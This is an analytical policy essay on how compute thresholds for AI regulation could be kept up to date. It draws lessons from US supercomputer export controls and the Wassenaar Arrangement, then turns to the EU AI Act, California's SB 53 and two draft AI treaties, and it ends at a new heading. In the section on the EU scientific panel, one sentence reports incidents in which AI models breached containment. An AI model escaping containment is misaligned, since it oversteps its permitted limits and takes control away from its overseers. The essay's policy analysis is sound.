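CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from 1996. Its members keep common lists of weapons and of dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses. The arrangement is voluntary, and each government writes the lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that members can no longer overturn one another's decisions, and that a member is free to sell what another has refused to sell. The members can therefore change a threshold on the lists without any parliament ratifying it, but the change affects a country's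 exporters only once their own government adopts it.

### The check that Congress added

Under the 1996 rules, American exporters had to judge for themselves whether a buyer in China or Russia was civilian or military. Soon afterwards, 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998).

The National Defense Authorization Act for 1998, enacted in November 1997, required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before they shipped any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the riskier countries. If a department such as Defense or Energy objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. The president could raise this notification level, but first had to send Congress a report and wait 180 days. The report had to describe how far other countries already offered comparable computers, list every significant military use at the new level,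 and assess what those uses would mean for US security.

The wait delayed only part of each change. In August 2000 President Clinton raised the licensing level to 28,000 MTOPS with immediate effect, but GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) notes that the notification level would stay at 12,500 until February 2001. Until then, a company could sell a 25,000-MTOPS computer to a civilian buyer in China without a licence if it gave notice and nobody objected within ten days, which was a fairly small burden for a single sale.

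Computer companies still wanted a shorter wait. Industry representative Dan Hoydysh asked Congress to cut it to 30 days at a May 2000 hearing of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs (*Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers*, 2000). The committee's chairman, Fred Thompson, worried that a very short review would leave Congress with no real oversight. He pointed out that the review applied to the general threshold and did not delay individual exports.

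Congress later set the wait at 60 days, the period that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) cites. The difference would matter more for AI. If the compute needed for a given ability fell sixfold a year, a threshold would be 2.4 times too high after a 180-day wait and 1.3 times too high after a 60-day one.

### What the auditors found

GAO repeatedly examined the reasons for raising the level and found them inadequate. Its 1998 report looked at the 1996 increase, which came before the act. The administration had relied mainly on a Stanford University study's conclusion that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would soon be impossible to control, but GAO found no empirical evidence for this in the study. Officials also could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS as the level for military buyers. Export licences issued for fast computers fell from 395 in the 1995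 fiscal year to 42 in 1997.

The reports the act required were not much better. The August 2000 report covered 22 of the 172 known military uses of computers at or below the new level. Another report, in December 2001, justified the rise from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that computers that fast would be widely available within months. It named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted the companies and found that by May 2002 only one, Unisys, was making them.

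The prediction had come from the computer industry, and a letter from an industry coalition had prompted the change. The Commerce Department did no formal study of foreign supply, and senior officials told GAO they lacked the resources for one. Defense officials said the market and what the administration believed it could control had determined the figure, rather than the computers' military uses. Yet computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the US military's computing requirements.

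The Commerce Department replied that it had reviewed the matter thoroughly. The State Department accepted that the report to Congress had gaps but thought its main conclusion was still right, because buyers could link smaller computers together. That argument is serious, but the administration could have made it in the report and supported it with evidence.

These findings had little effect on the threshold, because an inadequate report did not stop a change and the shorter wait meant that the audits came too late. The 190,000 threshold took effect in March 2002, and GAO published its criticism that August. The next change took effect in April 2006, two months before GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the president's report had again failed to meet the act's three requirements in full. If an AI treaty requires a technical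 body to justify a new threshold, an independent reviewer should check the justification before the threshold takes effect and have the power to send it back if it is poor.

### Why a higher number did not help

The controls applied to individual computers, but engineers had learned to link ordinary computers into clusters that split a problem and work on its parts at the same time. By early 2000 they had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the level that Clinton announced in August. One of the clusters in GAO's 2000 report was at a research centre in India, a country subject to the controls.

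Raising the level to 70,000 would not have solved the problem, because the owner of a cluster can add more machines. Lowering it far enough to cover the individual machines would have put ordinary office computers back under control. In an analysis that GAO quotes, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

Experts disagreed about how much clusters could do. Officials at Los Alamos, another US weapons laboratory, said that a cluster was harder to operate than to build, because without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. The Defense Department concluded in an October 2001 analysis that clusters did not match a stand-alone supercomputer's capabilities. GAO's two complaints about the controls are consistent if a cluster is a usable but inferior substitute. In 2000 it called the controls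 ineffective because of clusters, and in 2002 it objected that a higher control threshold would give China and others machines they had struggled to build themselves.

MTOPS was also inaccurate for single machines. It depended heavily on the processor's clock rate and left out the time to fetch data from memory and the speed of the connections between parts. Because it counted simple operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had come to do quickly, it could overstate a machine's scientific computing power by up to a factor of two. The Stanford study concluded in 1995 that technological change was making MTOPS a poor benchmark. By 2000, government experts and company representatives had told GAO that it was outdated and invalid.

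The government kept using MTOPS anyway. Some defenders argued that an imperfect benchmark was better than none, and that everyone knew how to work with this one. The law also made MTOPS hard to replace. In January 2001 Clinton supported ending the controls because no meaningful standard existed, but kept them because the 1998 act required them. The Commerce Department told GAO in 2002 that it needed a change in the law to replace MTOPS. A proposal to repeal the act's computer provisions failed in the House of Representatives in May 2003, by 217 votes to 207. Drafters who write a particular unit of measurement into a treaty could create the same difficulty, even if they make the threshold easy to change.

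### Adjusted Peak Performance

Officials had been considering alternatives since 1999. One was to count a computer's processors, but experts did not agree on how to define a processor. More precise formulas would have required even more confidential data from manufacturers. In 2004 the Defense and Energy departments assessed the government's own needs and compared the results of speed tests. This work led to Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), a measure described by the Bureau of Industry and Security.

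APP counts only floating-point operations on long (64-bit) numbers, which matter most in scientific work. It also gives more weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and were especially useful for military research. For a computer with both kinds of processor,

APP = 0.9V + 0.3N

where V is the peak speed of the vector processors and N is the peak speed of the others, both in teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations per second). The result is in weighted teraflops. At the new level of 0.75, a vector computer needed a licence above about 0.83 teraflops, and a computer with ordinary processors needed one only above 2.5. The weight of 0.3 was a rough approximation of how ordinary processors compared with vector ones over a range of tasks.

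The United States and Japan took the proposal to Wassenaar in April 2005. A technical working group recommended it in September, and the members adopted it in December. The US rule followed on 24 April 2006. The change therefore came about a year after governments had a specific proposal, but more than a decade after the Stanford study's warning.

The new measure did not stop anyone from building a cluster. Officials chose a level that took into account Chinese clusters on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers, and concentrated on special-order machines that few companies could make. This was a sensible use of inspectors' time, but it meant that the government controlled the computers it could, whether or not those included every computer that could help design a weapon. A technical body for AI could be similarly tempted to define covered systems as those it can inspect.

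Officials also had to convert several lower levels to APP, including one of 6 MTOPS for countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. For that level, they calculated the APP of the Intel 386, a chip with a similar MTOPS rating. For software and technology, Wassenaar set a level based on the chips that manufacturers expected to be making two years later, at the end of 2007. The Bureau of Industry and Security also found a rule on licence applications that still used 500 MTOPS, because officials had overlooked it each time they raised the main level. A treaty that states its threshold once and refers to it everywhere else would avoid that mistake.

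### A yearly cycle with a veto

Wassenaar still updates its lists every year. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, its members meet in Vienna, usually in December, for a plenary that decides by consensus, and subsidiary bodies prepare recommendations for it. An Experts Group deals with the lists. The 42 members include the United States, Japan, India, Russia and most EU countries, but not China.

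In 2025 the Wassenaar Arrangement's members revised entries on lasers, cameras and other goods, and removed certain temperature sensors that no longer had military significance, according to its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They were due to meet again in December 2026.

But any member can still block a change. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the members have needed Russia's agreement on arms-related controls, even though many of them are trying to keep the controlled goods from Russia. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's review of 2025, reports that a Russian veto prevented several additions to the lists. Smaller updates went through. In 2024 US and European officials discussed excluding Russia or continuing without it, an idea that WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion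 from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) calls "Wassenaar minus one". Russia was still a member at the end of 2025.

A growing number of governments have instead adopted the blocked controls outside the arrangement. The EU can do this easily because the European Commission can amend the EU's common list by itself unless the member states or the European Parliament object. It amended the list seven times between September 2021 and December 2025, according to a Commission report. The 2025 update included items that EU member states had endorsed but that had not won unanimous support in the export control groups (University of Liège, 2025).

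The update announced in September 2026 adds certain advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The Wassenaar chair's summary for 2025 does not mention chips, so these entries probably come from the extra commitments EU members made to one another.

Acting outside Wassenaar avoids the veto but is not especially quick. According to *Check your material master* (2026), a notice from the software company AEB, the EU published the new list on 19 November 2026. That was 350 days after the end of the plenary whose decisions the list implemented. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, a compute threshold would be almost three times too high after the same delay. Exporters in countries outside the smaller group can also keep selling the goods.

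### Loosening is easier than tightening

Supercomputer export controls are the closest precedent for a compute threshold in an AI treaty, but governments mostly raised the supercomputer threshold, while a treaty would usually need to lower its own. As computers improved, the supercomputer threshold became too strict, and computer companies that lost sales, or feared they would, pressed the government to raise it. If an AI treaty aimed to cover every model with a dangerous ability, an outdated threshold would usually be too loose. The companies that understood the problem best would often gain from leaving it alone, so the treaty could not count on them to ask for a correction.

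A government acting alone can also loosen a control more easily than it can tighten one. When the United States raised its threshold to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002, the other Wassenaar members were still at 28,000. GAO concluded that American exporters had gained an advantage over foreign competitors. State Department officials worried only that the move would make later agreements harder. Lowering an AI threshold alone would put a government's own developers at a disadvantage, so the government would have a strong reason to wait for others.

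Once a fast computer was on sale everywhere, requiring a licence did little to keep it from a foreign weapons programme, so officials could reasonably remove the requirement. AI thresholds are different, because a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon does not become safer when more developers can train one. Wide availability might make an AI threshold impossible to enforce, but it would not by itself show that the threshold was too low.

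Export controls were also national rules, which a president could change by regulation after notifying Congress. Under an AI treaty, governments would be limiting their own industries and would want more say over each change. The 1998 act required a report and a waiting period before the president could loosen the control. Treaty drafters could give governments that say by requiring a similar justification and wait before anyone raises a compute threshold, and could let reductions, the most urgent decisions, take effect much sooner.

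## The EU AI Act: a compute threshold that officials can amend

A US president could revise the supercomputer threshold quickly because no other government had to consent. The European Union has tried to make a rule that binds 27 countries similarly quick to change. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the figure without national ratification, unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects. The Commission has not yet used this power, although many have thought the threshold outdated since at least mid-2025.

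### A presumption that officials can correct

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, apply to models with "systemic risk". A model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities" (European Commission, *Article 51*), meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models (European Commission, *Recital 111*). The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

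Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*.

A developer can contest the presumption through a procedure set out on the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can attach arguments that the model poses no systemic risk, for example that it is well behind the most advanced ones. If officials accept the argument, the duties end when the developer hears of the decision. If they reject it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

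The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. Annex XIII, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces, lists seven criteria:

- the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model)
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or related figures such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
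- results on benchmarks, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which officials presume to be high once 10,000 registered EU businesses have access
- the number of registered end users

A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but must give new reasons.

These powers make a badly placed threshold less harmful. Developers of ordinary models can argue for an exemption if the threshold is too low, and if it is too high, officials can still apply the rules to a model below it, such as one distilled from a stronger model using only 10²³ FLOP. But each case takes staff time, and officials may never hear of a small model whose developer believes it falls short of the frontier.

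Judging models against the most advanced ones also leaves a gap in the criteria. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would remain just as dangerous after newer models overtook it, but its capabilities would no longer match those of the most advanced models. The Commission might then have to justify designating it by its impact, such as its number of users. An AI treaty aimed at a particular danger would need a criterion that did not change as models advanced.

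The Commission has set another compute threshold without formally changing the law. Under its 2025 guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video, though some models that meet these criteria are excluded and some that don't are included. Officials consulted the public for a month beforehand. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Developers still have good reason to follow them because the Commission bases its enforcement on them. An AI treaty's secretariat could publish similar guidance on borderline cases, though it would carry less weight if the secretariat could not fine companies.

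### How a delegated act works

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the 10²⁵ threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by delegated act, a binding measure it adopts under a power that the Parliament and the Council have given it. Article 97 sets out the procedure. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, restates part of Article 97, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI* includes the paragraphs on consultation and notification.

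| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide that the threshold needs changing | Commission | None |
| Consult experts chosen by each member state | Commission | None |
| Adopt the act and notify the Parliament and the Council | Commission | Notification as soon as it adopts the act |
| Object, if they wish | Parliament or Council | Three months, which either can extend by three |
| Entry into force | – | After that period, or sooner if both say they will not object |

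The experts from member states advise but do not vote. Under the EU's founding treaties, the Parliament can block a delegated act only with a majority of all its members, which is 361 of 720. The Council can block one only if at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, object. France and Germany together could not block a new threshold without other governments, though either could have blocked a text that needed consensus.

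The Parliament and the Council gave the Commission the power to amend the threshold for five years from 1 August 2024, and the power renews automatically unless one of them objects. Either can also revoke it at any time, though acts already in force remain valid. The founding treaties allow delegation only for "non-essential" parts of a law, so the Commission could not use a new threshold to change the Act's basic purpose.

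The threshold would lose fairly little accuracy during the objection period. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, a threshold that was right on the day of adoption would be 1.3 times the right level after three months and 1.7 times after six. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year, the threshold would be 1.6 times the right level after three months and 2.4 times after six.

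The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators, and amend the criteria in Annex XIII. US officials who wanted to replace MTOPS, the old measure of computer speed, said they needed a change in the law. The Commission would probably also need a change in the law to drop training compute altogether, but it can give other measures more importance in the meantime.

### Why the number is still 10²⁵

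The official text consolidated to 27 July 2026 still has the original threshold. The Commission does not appear to have adopted or formally proposed a different one by early December, so the delay seems to have come before the first step in the table.

In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, as well as a way to rebut the presumption, probably a broader one than Article 52 provides. Nine months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to an update, despite requests from experts and governments.

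The EU's legislators could also have changed the number themselves when they adopted the Digital Omnibus in July 2026, less than eight months after the Commission proposed it. They postponed some duties and edited the list of delegated powers in Article 97, but left Article 51 unchanged. According to Bertuzzi, the Commission had preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider reforms. The package moved quickly partly because rules on high-risk systems would otherwise have started to apply in August, although the technical standards for them were not ready. The compute threshold had no such deadline.

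Meanwhile, the number of models above the threshold has grown. The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 by June 2025. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the following months. The exact count is uncertain because many companies do not disclose their training compute. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

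The Commission has had technical advice on this problem. From September 2024 to June 2025, its Joint Research Centre, the EU's in-house science service, ran a pool of outside experts who wrote six reports. They worked closely with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025). One of the reports, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), was written for the Centre and does not represent the Commission's position. Ansari cites its recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP.

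Erben and colleagues also propose "dynamic threshold adjustment", with regular reviews and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. They suggest that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training. Officials would then learn of a large model before its developer had spent most of the money on it. Developers would need clearer guidance on how certain they must be that a planned run will exceed the threshold.

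Whether 10²⁶ is a better threshold depends on whether it should follow the frontier or cover a fixed level of ability. Suppose 10²⁵ was exactly right when the Act entered into force in August 2024, 28 months ago. If frontier training compute has kept doubling every six months, a threshold that follows the frontier should have risen about 25-fold since then. If the compute needed for a given ability has fallen threefold a year, the threshold should have fallen 13-fold to keep covering all models as capable as those it covered in August 2024.

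The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports raising the threshold, because it compares models with the most advanced current ones. But Article 51(3) lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to change the number, and these usually justify lowering it. The Commission could therefore defend a change in either direction. Besides reducing paperwork, a higher threshold would end the automatic duties for some models more capable than the best ones of 2024, unless officials designated them individually.

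Caution is also reasonable, because companies plan large training runs well in advance. Bertuzzi describes the issue as a test of how adaptable rules can coexist with legal predictability. But a published timetable for reviews would give companies more certainty than an open-ended debate. The Act already has a timetable for a different definition, since the European Commission must review the list of high-risk uses of AI every year, according to its published questions and answers. Article 51 requires a change to the compute threshold when necessary, but sets no deadline for the Commission to decide whether a change is necessary.

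### The scientific panel

The Act also creates a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 90* page lists what an alert must contain, including the relevant facts, the panel's reasons and a contact point at the developer. After informing the AI Board, where member states are represented, the Commission may investigate. It may also designate the model as posing systemic risk.

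An alert could be an important correction to an outdated threshold, because the experts do not have to wait for a developer to come forward and can include information they gathered on their own initiative. But the Commission does not have to act on an alert, and each alert concerns only one model. The panel cannot set a new threshold, and Article 97 does not require the Commission to consult it about one, although Recital 111 calls on the AI Office to engage with scientists, industry and civil society.

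The panel's members did not take up their posts until June 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force and ten months after the duties for general-purpose models began. Its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and its vice-chair is Nicolas Moës (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel's experts contributed questions that the AI Office put to OpenAI and Anthropic after incidents in which models breached containment. On 23 November the experts discussed future work on evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The account mentions neither a qualified alert nor advice on the threshold, though the Commission had invited members to suggest topics.

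A new panel can sensibly put urgent incidents first, but it may then neglect routine maintenance. This is another reason for an AI treaty to give its technical body fixed reporting dates.

Good advice also requires accurate data. The Future Society and other groups complained in an open letter, which Uuk summarises, that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute use and test results. Without such checks, a company could stay below even a well-chosen threshold by undercounting its compute.

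### California's yearly advice

California also uses a compute threshold, but its legislature has kept the power to change it. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above the EU's threshold but below California's. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

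By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must assess whether these definitions still fit the technology and advise the legislature on any changes. It must consider whether a developer could tell in advance whether a rule would apply, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency update the threshold by regulation, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

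California's yearly report forces officials to review the threshold, while the EU's procedure has no such requirement. But California's threshold stays the same until legislators pass a new law and the governor signs it. The state's laws usually take effect on the following 1 January, so even a recommendation that legislators accepted immediately could take a year to apply. If the required compute fell threefold a year, the threshold would by then be three times too high. A treaty could set a fixed date for advice, as California does, and let officials amend the threshold themselves, as the EU does.

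### International bodies

No international body has a comparable power. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. States that join must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. This definition will go out of date slowly, but it covers modest software as well as frontier models, and an inspector could not use it to decide which training runs to check.

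The convention provides for a Conference of the Parties, which can exchange information, consider amendments and recommend how to interpret the text, but cannot change the definition. To change it, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers must approve an amendment and every party must then accept it. One government could therefore hold up a new definition for all the others by not replying. In November 2024, the committee that negotiated the convention also adopted HUDERIA, a non-binding method that governments may use to assess the risks of AI systems.

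The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, but they have no authority over any legal definition. They write a yearly summary that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the Assembly planned for them to present the first at a meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026.

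The International AI Safety Report has a narrower subject, the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. It grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. Its second full edition came out in February 2026, after two shorter updates the previous autumn meant to keep it current. It summarises evidence without recommending particular policies, and it too cannot alter a legal threshold.

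The UN panel and the Safety Report could still supply the evidence for a treaty's threshold, much as the expert panels do for the ozone treaty. But the ozone panels report to a yearly meeting that can turn their findings into binding limits, while each government receives the AI assessments separately and decides for itself whether to act.

Some governments want to go further. Finland and Norway are leading a push for an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries have joined and the EU supports it, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. The United States has opposed international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation. EU leaders hope the Democrats' victory in the November congressional elections will make an agreement easier to reach, though Commission President Ursula von der Leyen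 has said it would take time.

### What rivals would lack

The EU can give its officials this power because its members have already accepted common institutions across a wide range of policy. A government that loses a vote on AI rules keeps the benefits of the single market and may win a later vote on something else. The United States and China have no comparable relationship. Either could leave an AI treaty if a technical body adopted a threshold it disliked, and the treaty would lose much of its purpose.

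An EU regulation also applies directly to companies. Once a new threshold is in force, developers must follow it even if no national parliament acts, and the Court of Justice can settle disputes about what it means. In the methyl bromide case, by contrast, a US court held that it could not enforce later decisions under the ozone treaty as law. An AI treaty would depend on each country's courts and regulators to apply an amended threshold, and some might refuse.

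The option to revoke also makes delegation easier to accept. If the Commission abused its power over the threshold, either the Parliament or the Council could take that power away, with effect from the day after the decision was published. Under a treaty, governments would normally need an amendment to do that, unless the drafters had included a way to suspend the technical body's powers. Such a clause might make rival governments more willing to grant those powers, but they would have to agree how many of them could trigger it, because letting a single government do so would amount to giving each one a veto.

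The stakes are also lower in the EU, where crossing the threshold brings duties to test and report, whereas some proposed treaties would ban training above a certain level. Many of the developers above 10²⁵ FLOP are American or Chinese, so keeping the threshold strict would do little harm to domestic industry in most EU countries. France and Germany, which have AI companies to protect, have pressed for a higher threshold. In a treaty between the United States and China, both governments would have such companies to protect, and the threshold would limit what those companies could build.

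## Draft AI treaties and their update clauses

No treaty in force limits how powerful an AI system a company or government may build. The nearest thing to official negotiations is an agreement that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached in September 2026. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the two countries would discuss the technology's risks and benefits and set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House's deadline for the next meeting was November.

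The American and Chinese governments do not yet use the same term for their subject. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text, which covers "SI incidents", and the Chinese text, which covers "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind, so the two terms probably mean the same thing here, but researchers use "super intelligence" for systems far beyond human ability. As of 17 November, the talks had not yet taken place, and public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

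A binding treaty is therefore some way off, but researchers have already drafted versions of one. The two with the most detailed update clauses date from 2025. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book arguing that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) shares much of that draft's wording but puts the United States and China in charge.

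Both drafts ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for stricter duties. They also ban further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP, and require governments to report runs above 10²² FLOP in advance. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by ability, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose 10²⁴ FLOP because they did not expect models trained with less, using the methods of mid-2025, to be dangerous, and because it left some room for better methods. The limit was slightly below the compute used to train strong models at the time, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Hobbyists are unlikely to cross the 10²² threshold by accident, because a run of that size takes about a week on 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

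### Who can change the threshold

In each draft, a Director-General heads a permanent technical body, and a council of governments supervises it. The drafts differ mainly in who sits on the council.

| | Book draft | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 states: the UN Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected ones | The United States and China at first |
| Approval of a new threshold | Majority of members present and voting | Both governments |
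| Emergency change | Director-General, for 30 days | Director-General, for 30 days, but either government has a veto |
| Amendment of the articles | Every party | The council, by consensus |
| Review conference | Every three years | Every three years |

The emergency power lets the Director-General immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research, without waiting for governments to decide, "in the case where inaction poses a security risk". The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Provisional controls under the 1961 drug convention need a vote first but last until the final decision.

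The three-yearly reviews have a smaller role, because the Director-General and the council can act at any time to keep the threshold current. Without such action, if the compute needed for a given capability fell to a third each year, the threshold would be out of date by a factor of 27 by the next review. Scher and colleagues modelled the reviews on the five-yearly conferences of the nuclear and biological weapons treaties, but shortened the interval because AI is "prone to rapid shifts", and they say it "may need to be further shortened". The review conference is the draft's only regular meeting open to all parties, and it cannot change the text. A shorter interval would let countries outside the council be heard more often, but would not make the threshold more accurate.

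### Lowering the ban tenfold

Suppose officials discover that a model trained with 2 × 10²³ FLOP can help a novice make a biological weapon, and the Director-General decides to lower the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. Under the drafts, officials would have a good chance of discovering such a capability, because governments must report training runs of this size before they start, and the technical body can obtain copies of the models and test them.

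The new limit takes effect on day 0. A developer about to start a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP has to cancel or shrink it. If a similar run is already under way, the government responsible probably has to stop it, because both drafts require parties to halt any run they find above the threshold. Models already trained with more than 10²³ FLOP remain legal to use, since the ban applies only to training.

The council has until day 30 to approve the change. In the book draft, members try to reach consensus and vote if they haven't reached it after 24 hours, though the text does not specify when the 24 hours begin. If all 15 vote, eight can keep the lower limit. If one abstains and the others split seven to seven, the change fails. Because the council needs ten members for a quorum, six opponents may also be able to block the change by staying away until the 30 days run out.

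In the draft by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China can end the lower limit alone, perhaps before day 30. Each can veto the technical body's decisions, with no stated time limit, so either might cancel the change on the day it took effect. The draft also leaves unclear whether silence counts as consent. The emergency clause requires the council's approval but makes that approval "subject to the veto power" of each member. If China had not replied by day 30, the United States could argue that China had not used its veto and that the limit therefore stood. China could reply that the council had never approved it.

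If approval fails, the ban threshold returns to 10²⁴ FLOP. This benefits governments whose developers want to train models with between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, and under either draft those governments can bring it about without a majority. The benefit is limited, however, because these training runs still need permission.

Under the book draft, a training run can go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days of the report, but the agency can extend its review as often as it likes. It can also pause a whole class of runs if monitoring reveals worrying abilities. A Director-General who lost the council vote could therefore still delay many of the same runs one by one, although governments could appeal against long delays. Scher and colleagues require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, so Washington could refuse every Chinese run above 10²³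 even after Beijing had vetoed the lower ban, and Beijing could do the same to American developers.

Neither draft settles whether the Director-General could impose the lower limit again on day 31. If so, repeated 30-day reductions could keep it in place for years without the council's approval. If not, the threshold would go back up even if the danger remained. Drafters could allow a single renewal, or let an emergency reduction stand until the council votes to reverse it. Under the second option, opponents would have to win a vote to end the reduction and could no longer end it by staying away.

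### Is a lower threshold a technical change?

Opponents could also argue that the Director-General had no power to lower the ban's threshold. Under Article XIV of the book draft, revisions to the treaty's articles are amendments, and the 10²⁴ threshold is in Article IV. A government might add that banning runs the treaty had allowed under supervision is a fundamental change.

The case for treating the reduction as technical is stronger. Article IV authorises the secretariat to modify the thresholds, and the revision clause lets it change specific definitions with a majority vote of the council. But disputes under the treaty go to the council rather than an independent court. The council decides most matters by majority, so the eight members who had approved the lower limit could also rule that eight votes were enough.

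This classification matters because an amendment is much harder to adopt. A third of the parties must support considering it, and then every party must accept it. But under the next paragraph of *Article XIV*, a proposal the council recommends passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days, much like an uncontested change to the chemical weapons schedules. It is unclear from the text whether this is another route for amendments or a way to adopt lesser changes. If the 90-day rule does cover amendments, a government that wants to block one has to object openly, rather than simply never reply.

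The introduction to the book draft suggests that negotiators might move such figures out of the treaty text. An annex would be the natural place, but moving the threshold there could make it harder to change. Under the treaty, the full Conference of the Parties revises annexes, acting on the council's recommendation. A change that needed eight votes in the 15-member council would then also need a vote among all the parties, and the conference is required to meet only once a year.

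In the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China have little reason to argue about whether a change is technical or an amendment, because each can block either kind. The one advantage of an amendment for other parties is that the council must send them the proposal with an explanation. But they cannot vote on it, and the council does not have to adopt their suggestions.

### Other limits that depend on the ban

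Lowering the ban's threshold tenfold would also weaken the rule on unmonitored chips. Both drafts allow clusters equivalent to up to 16 H100s outside inspected facilities. Scher and colleagues chose that size partly because such a cluster would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes secret violations impractical. The same cluster would reach 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days. To restore the two-year margin, the limit would have to fall to the equivalent of between one and two H100s.

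The Director-General could change the cluster limit by the same emergency procedure, but inspectors might not be able to enforce a lower limit, and changing it quickly helps only if they can. Scher and colleagues think the limit might have to fall to eight chips at some point, and they already expect 16 to be challenging to enforce, because small clusters are hard to find.

The drafts also limit the compute used in each training run, without specifying whether successive runs on the same model should be added together. After the reduction, a developer could train a model with slightly less than 10²³ FLOP and then improve it in nine further runs, each just under the separate 10²³ limit for later training, which would bring the total close to the old ban's threshold. Officials would know about these runs in advance and could object, but a rule that counted all the compute used on a model would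 be much easier to defend.

### Raising the ban

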